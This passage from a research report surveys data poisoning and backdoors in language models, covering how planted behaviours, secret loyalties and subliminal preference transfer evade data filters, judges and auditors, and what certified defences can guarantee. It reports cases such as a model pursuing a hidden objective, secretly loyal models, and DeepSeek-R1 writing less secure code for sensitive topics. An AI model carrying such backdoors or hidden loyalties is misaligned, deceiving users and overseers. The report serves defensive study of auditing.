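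A developer could remove such numbers, or stop the model from repeating them. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a marker that is harder to filter. The dataset's owner chooses a secret prompt and a random secret response, then adds texts that teach the model to answer the prompt with the response, although neither appears in those texts. By this report's definition, the marker is a backdoor planted for a benign purpose.

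To check a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and looks at the model's ℓ most likely tokens at each position of the response. If the model did not train on the marked data, each token of the secret response appears in that list with probability ℓ/*V*, where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. The number of matches *T* over a response of *L* tokens then follows a binomial distribution:

Pr[*T* = *t*] = C(*L*, *t*) (ℓ/*V*)^*t* (1 − ℓ/*V*)^(*L*−*t*).

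The experiments used lists of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 49,136, so the chance of matching all five tokens of one response is (20/49,136)⁵, or about 1 in 10¹⁷. The team tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model with four secrets of five tokens each. The marker made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and the probability of getting so many matches by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵. The models' scores on standard benchmarks did not drop noticeably.

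The owner needs to know the developer's tokenizer and model architecture, and to see the model's most likely tokens, not just its final text. The largest model tested is also small by commercial standards. A successful test gives the owner strong evidence that the developer used the marked data, but doesn't show what else the developer used. A failed test might only mean that the model didn't learn the marker. The method also shows that a model can learn a response that appears nowhere in its corpus, so searching the corpus for a suspected payload could find nothing even if the model has learned it.

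### A defender has no document to test

Every test described so far starts with a text that the tester already has or has planted. A defender worried about poisoning usually doesn't have the poisoned text, because the attacker wrote it and has no reason to share it.

The defender could use pages from a public web crawl as candidates. Suppose there are 260 million pages, the model was trained on 250 of them that are poisons, and the test performs as it did for documents seen once, with a true-positive rate of 3.8% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It would flag at least 2.6 million pages, including only nine or ten of the poisons. Poisons that share a trigger may reinforce one another and be easier to detect, as repeated documents are. But even a perfect membership test would flag every page the developer used, nearly all of them harmless, and the defender would still have to work out which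 ones were malicious.

Prompting a model to output candidate training text works in some cases. Microsoft's scanner, for example, got fine-tuned models to output their poisoned training text. This approach is less promising for text that appeared only once in pretraining. Hayes and colleagues estimate that, of the training documents LiRA identified most confidently, even the easiest to extract would take over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. It can therefore be possible to detect that a model was trained on a document but impractical to extract the document from it.

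Membership inference is more useful once researchers suspect particular documents. If they find a set of web pages that seem designed to plant a backdoor, they could test whether the set as a whole was in the training data, provided they have similar pages that the developer did not use for comparison. A positive result would suggest that the pages were in the training data, but not that they caused any of the model's behavior.

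### When the behaviour is known but the cause is not

Two cases from 2025 show how much outsiders can learn about a model's training when they start with suspicious behaviour. In November, the security company CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive. About 19% of its answers contained vulnerabilities when prompts mentioned no such topic. This rose to 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location made no difference to the programming task.

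CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so it could rule out a filter on DeepSeek's own service as the cause. At least three explanations remain. DeepSeek could have trained the behaviour in deliberately, someone else could have poisoned its data, or the behaviour could be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. CrowdStrike thought deliberate training unlikely and suggested that the political training may have taught the model negative associations with certain groups, which then made its work for them worse. It did not establish this, and all three explanations fit the test results.

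The size of the effect is weak evidence about whether someone planted it. Planted backdoors with fixed triggers often work nearly every time, whereas this effect raised the rate by eight percentage points. But a careful attacker might prefer a small effect because it is harder to notice. Outsiders could learn more by testing DeepSeek-V3-Base, the openly published base model from which DeepSeek trained R1. If the base model lacked the effect, the cause would probably lie in later training, but the comparison could not show whether anyone intended the effect.

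The other case is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 users noticed that it sometimes searched the social network X for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The product displayed its searches, so outsiders could see the immediate source of the answer, which they usually can't do with a closed model.

Outsiders could also check whether Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts before each conversation, contained an instruction to consult Musk. The programmer Simon Willison got Grok to print the prompt and found no such instruction. He guessed that the model could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and had looked up Musk's opinion on that basis. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later and changed the system prompt.

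That explanation is plausible, but the displayed searches cannot confirm it. Training could also have rewarded answers that agreed with Musk, either on purpose or because raters assumed the company wanted this. The searches would have looked the same. To tell these possibilities apart, an outsider would need the examples and ratings from Grok's later training, which xAI has not published.

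## How much does seeing the training data help?

Seeing the training data helps an auditor a great deal when the poisoned examples look suspicious, because they suggest what to test in the model. It helps much less when the examples look harmless, as they do in several attacks that researchers have built.

### Auditors with and without the data

In the best-known comparison, the successful auditors had the weights as well as the data. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models, the scorers used in reinforcement learning, would rate highly. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this. Three had both the weights and the training data, and all three uncovered the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not uncover it. The successful teams' methods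 included searching the training data, writing prompts to expose the behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret.

This design cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the weights, because no team had one without the other. Only one team lacked both, so skill or luck might also explain its failure. The design also didn't test how often teams would report a hidden objective in a model without one, since the model they examined did have one.

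Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, varied access to the training data on its own. They studied the case of a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and has to spot malicious fine-tuning jobs. Their auditor was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It investigated 13 fine-tuned GPT models, eight made with published attacks and five harmless, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 10. They ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools.

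| What the agent could do | Attacks detected at a 1% false-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Query the model and its original version | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Run a standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Read training examples | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Read examples and query | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| Read, query and adapt the standard test to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All of these, plus summaries of the whole dataset and running code | 56.2% | 0.811 |

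The detection rates are less reliable than they look, because each row includes only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-positive rate means a single false alarm. When code execution was removed from the full set of tools, the detection rate fell from 56.2% to 4.2%, but the AUC stayed the same. The AUC is a better guide because it uses all the scores. By AUC, querying was only slightly better than guessing, and reading the data was much better.

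Seeing the data helped mainly because the agent could learn from it what to ask. In one audit, the agent read three training examples written in a cipher, worked out the cipher, and used it to ask a harmful question. The fine-tuned model answered, but the original model did not decode the question. In another audit, the agent found a backdoor's trigger in the training examples and confirmed that the trigger stopped the model from refusing. Without the data, an auditor might have to search through 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers.

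Some of the benefit depended on how thoroughly the agent used its access. When only 1% of the examples were malicious, the agent usually missed them until another model summarised the whole dataset. With the same access to examples and queries, having a second agent review ten separate audits raised the detection rate at zero false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%. Egler and colleagues did not give the agent the weights, so their results can't show whether weights could have replaced the data.

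### A model loyal to one politician

Lamerton and Roger trained secretly loyal Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. These models are harder to audit because their trigger is not a string. They tested the models without using the weights, and gave the auditor one of five levels of knowledge. At the first level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, the auditor also knew that the objective might be a secret loyalty. The third level added the condition that set off the behaviour. The fourth replaced that condition with the name of the politician the model was loyal to, and the fifth included both.

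Lamerton and Roger first tried five fixed techniques, such as asking the model about its loyalties or writing the start of its answer and letting it continue. They collected 30 answers for each technique, model and level. At the first three levels, the detection rate was 0%. A true rate of up to about 10% could still produce no detections in 30 answers, but the result was the same for every technique and model. Once the auditor knew the politician, the highest detection rate was 17%, from direct questions to the 7-billion-parameter model, and many combinations still produced no detections.

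They also used Petri, an AI agent that holds whole conversations with a model to draw out bad behaviour. Without the politician's name, Petri's scores did not reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones. With both the name and the condition, Petri set off the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, so even an auditor who knows the name and the condition needs a clean model for comparison.

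Reading the data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary ones in three proportions and drew 100 conversations at random from each mix. They had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, and checked how many of those rated 5 were poisoned.

| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations among those rated 5 | 95% confidence interval |
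|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 5 of 7 (71%) | 29% to 96% |
| 6.25% | 3 of 5 (60%) | 15% to 95% |
| 3.125% | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1% to 91% |

These counts are small, and their confidence intervals are wide. The monitor also missed many poisoned conversations. A sample of 100 conversations at the highest poisoning rate should contain 12 or 13 poisoned ones, but only five got the top rating. Still, one correct alarm may be enough to start an investigation, and the black-box auditors had no correct alarms until they knew who the politician was.

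The poisoned shares are also far higher than an attacker may need. Even 3.125% is almost 20,000 times the 0.00016% that was enough for the gibberish backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model. At 0.00016%, a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain no poison, so the monitor would have to read the entire corpus. In each of the three mixes, the monitor gave the top rating to two harmless conversations, about 2% of the harmless ones sampled. At that rate, it would flag about five million harmless documents in a corpus of 260 million, along with at most 250 poisoned ones.

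The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of models with hidden behaviours, built for testing auditors. Many of the models revealed their hidden behaviour when asked directly, until the researchers trained them not to.

### Tracing a behaviour back to documents

An auditor who has seen a model misbehave can search an open corpus for the cause. The simplest method is to look for the wording of the model's answer in the training documents. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Allen Institute's openly published models. It compares an average answer with 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds.

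The search is fast because the team sorts every position in the corpus in advance, alphabetically by the text that follows it. Finding a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the remaining range, so about 40 comparisons are enough for trillions of tokens. The program finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the corpus, keeps those made of the least common words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks them by how many relevant words they share with the prompt and the answer.

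A match shows that a phrase was in the training data, which no test of a closed model can establish so directly. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The model could have learned the same thing from a document with different wording. Small changes can also hide the true source. When *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, the original document no longer ranked first for longer passages. The German backdoor would be hard to trace for the same reason, since the model writes new German sentences that need not match any poisoned document.

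Influence functions address causation more directly. They estimate how a model's output would change if a training document counted slightly more. Let *L*(*d*) be the model's loss on document *d*, and *L*(*q*) its loss on the output *q* that the auditor wants to explain. Giving *d* a small extra weight ε shifts the best-fitting weights by about −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*d*), where *H*, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves in each direction. That shift changes the loss on *q* by −ε times

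influence(*d*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*d*).

A large positive influence means that training on *d* made the output more likely. For a model with a billion weights, *H* has 10¹⁸ entries, so anyone using this method has to approximate it.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several approximations on cases with known answers. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, which it could have learned only from their documents. When the model learned each fact from one document, a method called TRAK identified the right document about 90% of the time. When it learned each fact from 50 documents, TRAK recovered under 10% of them. A second method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. An ordinary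 keyword search did well throughout, because each fact had distinctive words.

Part of the problem is that the gradient of the usual loss, −log *p*, shrinks in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The tokens the model has learned best therefore contribute least to the gradient, and averaging over a long document dilutes their contribution further. When Yu and colleagues removed the factor of 1 − *p* and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens, the share of correct documents they recovered rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. This matters for poisoning because an attacker may plant hundreds of similar documents, which the model then learns very well.

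Versions that need less computation can handle large datasets. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) dropped the Hessian, used only the last four blocks of the network, and processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight GPUs. It tested the method on models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, a connection that someone reading the data might never have made. Given harmful answers unrelated to code, the method ranked insecure examples above secure ones with an AUC of 0.865 for a Mistral model, but only 0.604 for a Qwen model.

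These estimates are still not proof. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that several studies have found only a weak correspondence between influence scores and the actual effect of removing or reweighting the documents. The direct test is to retrain the model without them.

Tracing also needs an output to explain, and a backdoor produces no malicious output until someone uses the trigger. A company's logs might contain one after an attack. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) suggests getting one by fine-tuning a limited number of the model's parameters on a small fixed dataset. In controlled settings, this brought out hidden behaviours without the trigger, but nobody has yet compared it thoroughly with other auditing methods.

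### Lists of numbers that carry a preference

All of these methods work best when the poisoned text is visibly connected to the payload. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that it needn't be. The researchers instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the lists. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, as reported in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Teachers with broadly harmful behaviour passed that on too, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

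A simplified calculation shows why the content of the data matters so little. Suppose that the student starts with weights *θ* and the teacher has weights *θ* + Δ. On an input *x*, their outputs differ by about *J*(*x*)Δ, where *J*(*x*) describes how the output changes with the weights. One small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights by

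η × average of *J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)Δ,

where η is the learning rate. The part of this step that points towards the teacher is proportional to the average of ‖*J*(*x*)Δ‖², which can't be negative. Whatever the inputs are about, the step moves the student towards the teacher or leaves the distance unchanged to a first approximation. The calculation assumes that the two models start from the same weights, and the original effect mostly disappeared when they did not.

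Gisler and colleagues found the effect in ordinary prose. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, had it reword sentences, and discarded any rewording that changed the meaning. When the model was instructed to love dolphins, training a student on its rewordings of sentences about unrelated subjects raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points. Training on reworded sentences that insulted dolphins raised it by 18 points. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals.

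Even auditors who have the data do poorly against subliminal learning. Of the eight attacks that Egler and colleagues tested, their agent detected it least often. Influence functions don't reliably find the responsible examples either. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues ranked number lists by their estimated influence on a student model's favourite animal. Removing the top-ranked lists worked well for one Qwen model with a preference for dogs, but less well for elephants. In an OLMo model, ranking whole lists was nearly useless except for dogs. The team also had to know the animal in advance.

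An auditor may do better by training on the data than by reading it. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, fine-tuned the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher model with a hidden preference for an animal. They then looked for a weight change consistent across all the results, since the skills for each task should vary more than the hidden preference. Amplifying that change made the model mention the animal unprompted, so the auditor did not need to guess it. The method requires several varied datasets from the same teacher, and the team tested it only on animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model.

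A consistent preference is easier to expose than a conditional one. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) passed a teacher model's tendency to agree with users' false statements on to a student model, while excluding words of agreement and correction from the training signal. The student acquired about 63% of the effect, and four kinds of audit missed it.

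### Harmless examples that add up to a backdoor

A model can also generalise in unexpected ways from training examples that are individually harmless. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on outdated names for American birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. They also trained a model on the good intentions of the Terminator from the second film. When a prompt said the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the goals of that film's villainous Terminator. Neither the 1984 trigger nor the malicious behaviour appeared in the training examples.

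A suspicious reader might still notice such a dataset. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters on two other datasets by Betley and colleagues. An AI judge given knowledge of the attack caught every poisoned example in both. The other filter, based on unusual word frequencies, caught every poisoned example in the dataset that gave a model Hitler's persona, but none in the one about Israeli dishes. The text therefore contained clues, but a defender would not normally know which attack to look for.

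Inspecting or testing part of a dataset can also mislead because data that has little or no effect alone can change a model's behaviour once ordinary data is added. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher model that always spoke German to write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A Qwen model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Similarly, adding 20,000 modern bird names to the archaic ones raised the share of 19th-century answers to Michael from about 8% to 72%.

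The team's explanation is that, in the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without the German influence, which leaves the name. In a simple statistical model of this, the strength of the backdoor is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀)),

where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, and *a* and *c* represent the model's resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the name. With the team's illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisons alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%.

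A developer who buys data from a contractor might train a small model on it, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing the purchased data with similar data of its own. In the experiments, clean data strengthened the poison only when it resembled the poisoned examples. General instructions had no such effect in the German and bird-name experiments. The language models were also small, and the team didn't test pretraining.

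### Phantom Transfer

Subliminal learning usually works only when the teacher and student models started from the same weights, which makes it less useful to an attacker. Draganov and colleagues describe a method without this requirement. They told Google's Gemma 3 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to feel positive about a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary requests briefly. They then deleted every answer in which a list of keywords or an AI judge found a trace of the target. The remaining answers were short and dull, such as a definition of an API, but models from other families still picked up the preference when trained on them.

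The team then tried 11 defences that work on the data. Two of the strongest were a judge given the target and exact details of how the attack worked, and a model that rewrote every answer. The table gives results for GPT-4.1 trained on data from Gemma 3. Attack success is the share of about 50 questions, such as "Name your favourite ____", that GPT-4.1 answered with the target.

| Target | Poisoned examples the judge caught | Success after removing a random 10% of the data | Success after the judge's filter | Success after rewriting |
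|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The highest detection rate for either the judge or the word-frequency filter was 5.8%, even when they were given information about the attack. The versions given no information about the attack flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset, so their few correct detections were no better than chance. With so few questions, differences of about ten points between the success rates mean little. No defence worked consistently, but Draganov and colleagues understate the effect of rewriting when they call the reductions from the two strongest defences marginal. In the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, rewriting cut the success rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%. A classifier trained on real poisoned examples also stopped the attack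 for Stalin, though not for the other three targets.

The attack requires much more control over the training data than publishing a few web pages would give. Most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, and success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. An insider or a contractor who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset would have that much control. There is no evidence that 250 such examples in a large corpus would have any effect on a model trained on it.

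Questioning the finished model worked better than filtering the data. When the team asked the models trained to favour Reagan simple questions about what they liked, an AI judge noticed something wrong in 100% of evaluations, compared with 30% for a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when the team added a trigger, using 50,000 examples, half of which taught the model to favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. The informed judge and rewriting failed to prevent this behaviour, and neither questions nor Petri reliably exposed it.

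### When an auditor needs the data

An auditor doesn't always need the training data to find a hidden behaviour. Direct questions exposed the simple preferences planted in Phantom Transfer, and scanners have recovered triggers from weights alone. The data helps most when the trigger is narrow and the auditor doesn't know what to look for, because the poisoned examples may reveal both the trigger and the payload. Without the data, it is also hard to tell where a behaviour came from, as with the political effect in the code DeepSeek writes.

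An auditor who has all the training data still can't declare a model clean from the data alone, because an example's effect depends on the model being trained and the rest of the data. Training another model on the same data and testing it partly addresses this problem, but a backdoor planted through the data will stay hidden in that model too unless the tests include the trigger.

Records of where the data came from could help when the text itself shows no sign of poisoning. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model wrote each part of a dataset and testing that model for unwanted traits. The dolphin-loving model's sentences looked innocent, but anyone who had kept its instructions with them would have seen the problem at once. Such records help only if the attacker cannot edit them.

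## What guarantees become possible when the data and the training method are known?

A developer that knows its training data and uses a suitable training method can prove that a limited number of poisoned examples could not have changed a particular answer. For small image classifiers, such proofs have covered up to several hundred poisoned examples. For language models, the strongest proofs cover only fine-tuning data. The closest thing to a guarantee for pretraining comes from privacy research, and it is far too weak to rule out an attack with 250 poisoned examples.

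### What a certificate compares

Write *F*(*D*, *x*) for the answer that a model trained on dataset *D* gives to input *x*. A certificate of size *k* is a proof that

*F*(*D*′, *x*) = *F*(*D*, *x*) for every dataset *D*′ that differs from *D* by at most *k* examples.

The developer doesn't need to know whether *D* is clean. If *D* contains at most *k* poisons, the clean dataset is one of the possible *D*′, so the model gives the same answer it would have given if trained on the clean dataset. But the proof doesn't establish that there are at most *k* poisons, so someone has to argue that separately.

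Nobody can compute a certificate from the weights alone, because it also depends on the models that other datasets would have produced. Suppose a training program ignores its data and always outputs the same weights. The resulting model's answers are certified against any number of altered training examples. An ordinary training run might produce the same weights, but its model would lack that certificate if altering one example could have led to a model that gives different answers.

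### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates by training many models on separate parts of the data:

1. A hash function turns each training example into a number, which decides the part it goes into. For images, they simply add up the pixel values. The number depends only on the example itself, so a poison cannot push other examples into different parts.
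2. The developer trains one model on each part, with the examples sorted and the random seed fixed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Every model votes on each input, and the answer with the most votes wins. A fixed rule settles ties.

Adding or removing one training example changes one part, and therefore at most one model and one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the answer stands after *k* additions or removals whenever

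2*k* < *n*₁ − *n*₂.

Suppose 1,001 models vote 800 to 201. Adding 250 poisoned examples can reduce the 599-vote gap by at most 500, so the majority answer still wins by at least 99 votes. The certificate holds for up to 299 poisoned examples.

An attacker who edits existing examples can do more damage, because an edit amounts to removing one example and adding another. The new version may land in a different part, so one edit can affect two models. The certificate in this example therefore covers only 149 edits. This matters for web text, because a poisoned comment alters a page that might have been in the corpus anyway.

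The same reasoning covers backdoors, because the models vote on the input they receive, including any trigger. If each of 250 poisons corrupts one model, at most 250 of the 1,001 can respond to the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the underlying assumption that the trigger would not work on models trained on clean data. The operator must count the votes separately for each input, because a wide vote gap on ordinary test questions doesn't guarantee a wide gap on a question containing the trigger.

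### The price in accuracy

Even a unanimous vote can certify only about half as many poisons as there are models, so protection against 250 poisons takes roughly 500 models, each trained on a small fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories). The last column gives the number of additions or removals that the method could certify for at least half of the test images, counting only correct answers.

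| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | None, as the vote is wrong on most images |

Digits are easy enough for a model to learn something from 20 examples, and voting corrects most of its mistakes. On the photographs, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the certificate, because the weaker models disagreed more.

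*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains somewhat larger certificates by using each example to train several of the voters. There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if accurate answers require *n* clean examples, the number of poisons a dataset of *N* examples can tolerate is at most proportional to *N*/*n*. If that is right, partition and vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the voters learn as efficiently as possible.

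Language models need a great deal of data. Google pretrained its 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 13 trillion tokens. Divided among 1,001 models, that leaves about 13 billion tokens each, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model with about 650 million parameters. Training these small models would take much less computing in total than training the large one. But generating each token would require running all of them, about 650 billion parameters in total or 24 times as many as in the large model, and every model voting on the output would be weak. For the 260-billion-token corpus in the earlier examples, each model would have only about 13 million parameters.

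### Certificates for fine-tuned language models

Voting on text is also complicated because changing an early token affects everything that follows. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees. Stability means that no attacker with *k* changes can alter the output. Validity means that no such attacker can produce a particular harmful output, although harmless wording may change.

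For their largest ensemble, they divided 50,000 examples of an assistant calling outside tools into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the ensemble issue a different valid tool call. The ensemble chose the correct tool by vote 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Training took under two hours on one GPU, but a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 when that GPU ran the models one after another. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

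This certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so if poisoned pretraining data had given that model a backdoor, all 500 might vote for the payload. The certificate would be no smaller, because no change to the fine-tuning data would alter the result.

The guarantees were weaker for training on people's preferred answers. Ghitu and Wicker split a public dataset from Anthropic into 20 parts and trained models of 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters. If nine examples were changed, plain voting guaranteed the first token of the answer for 46%, 10% and 23% of prompts respectively. A run-off between the two leading tokens raised these figures to 42–62%. The guaranteed text still averaged only about one token.

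Voting worked better against an actual attack than these certificates guarantee. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate covered, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time on single models and less than 6% of the time on the ensembles. An attacker who designed the poisons to defeat the voting might succeed more often.

### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

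Differential privacy was invented to protect people whose records are in a dataset. It limits how much any one record can affect the result, so it also limits the harm one poisoned record can cause. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) proposed it as a general defence when an attacker can poison only a few examples.

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) gives the standard definition. A randomised training procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example, and any set *O* of possible results,

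Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *O*] + δ.

Suppose training on clean data would produce a model with a certain backdoor with probability *q*. If the training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private, training with one poisoned example produces a model with that backdoor with probability at most e^ε*q* + δ. Developers usually achieve differential privacy with DP-SGD, a version of ordinary training that caps each example's influence on each step and then adds random noise.

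To cover *k* poisons, change the dataset one example at a time and apply the inequality *k* times. The factors multiply, which gives

Pr[backdoor] ≤ e^(*k*ε) · *q* + δ(e^(*k*ε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained entirely in this way on the same data as Gemma 2. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose that clean training has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular backdoor. With five poisoned examples, the formula limits the chance to about 2.2%. With seven, the limit exceeds 100%, so it rules out nothing. With 250 poisoned examples, the factor is e^500, or about 10²¹⁷.

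Google's guarantee is even weaker for whole documents because it applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, which Google makes by packing documents together and cutting them up. The 250 poisoned documents that planted the gibberish backdoor averaged 1,680 tokens, and a document of that length would take up at least two sequences. Google's sampling could also include a document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately.

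To see what would be useful, suppose that a developer wants 250 poisoned sequences to raise the chance of a backdoor by no more than about tenfold. That requires e^(250ε) = 10, so

ε = ln 10 / 250 ≈ 0.009,

which is less than one two-hundredth of VaultGemma's. If each poison fills two sequences, ε has to be half that again.

Reaching such a value would be difficult, because a smaller ε requires more noise. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) explains that private training needs larger batches to offset the noise, and VaultGemma already used about half a million sequences per step. It still scored only 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 40%. Google puts VaultGemma's performance about five years behind that of ordinary models. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private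 Language Models* (2026), VaultGemma averaged 39.5% on a measure of factual accuracy for science topics, against 50.4% for Gemma 3. Privacy may not account for the whole difference, since Gemma 3 also had a newer design.

Multiplying the factor *k* times is a crude way to handle many poisons. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) instead calculates how *k* changes to the training data affect DP-SGD, and gets larger certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than an earlier analysis. It also covers attackers who slightly alter the input when they use the model. But its certificates require training many models to estimate how often training leads to each answer. A similar analysis might tighten the limit for VaultGemma, although Google released a single model rather than a vote among many models.

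Even without a useful limit, 250 poisons might not backdoor VaultGemma. In the 2019 experiments, private training resisted poisoning better than the theory predicted, though it still failed against enough poisons. However, *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes an early study in which DP-SGD gave some protection against other kinds of poisoning but had little success against backdoors.

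### Tracking every model that training could have produced

The guarantees so far require a developer to train differently. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, analyse a single model trained by more or less ordinary means. For each weight, their method keeps a lower limit *w*_L and an upper limit *w*_U that contain every value the weight could have reached under the permitted poisoning. At each training step, it works out the lowest and highest values, *g*_L and *g*_U, that poisoning could give the average gradient for that weight. With learning rate η, the new limits are

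*w*_L − η*g*_U and *w*_U − η*g*_L.

If every combination of weights within the final limits gives the same answer to an input, that answer has a certificate.

Training with this calculation usually takes less than twice as long. But the calculation treats each weight separately, as though the attacker could choose the worst poisons for every weight at once, so the limits grow looser as the network gets wider or deeper. In a test on MNIST where the attacker could change only the labels, a vote among 3,000 models gave stronger guarantees throughout, but training took about 20 hours, compared with seconds for the new method. For larger networks, such as one that steers a car from camera images, Sosnin and colleagues certified only the fine-tuning of the final layers.

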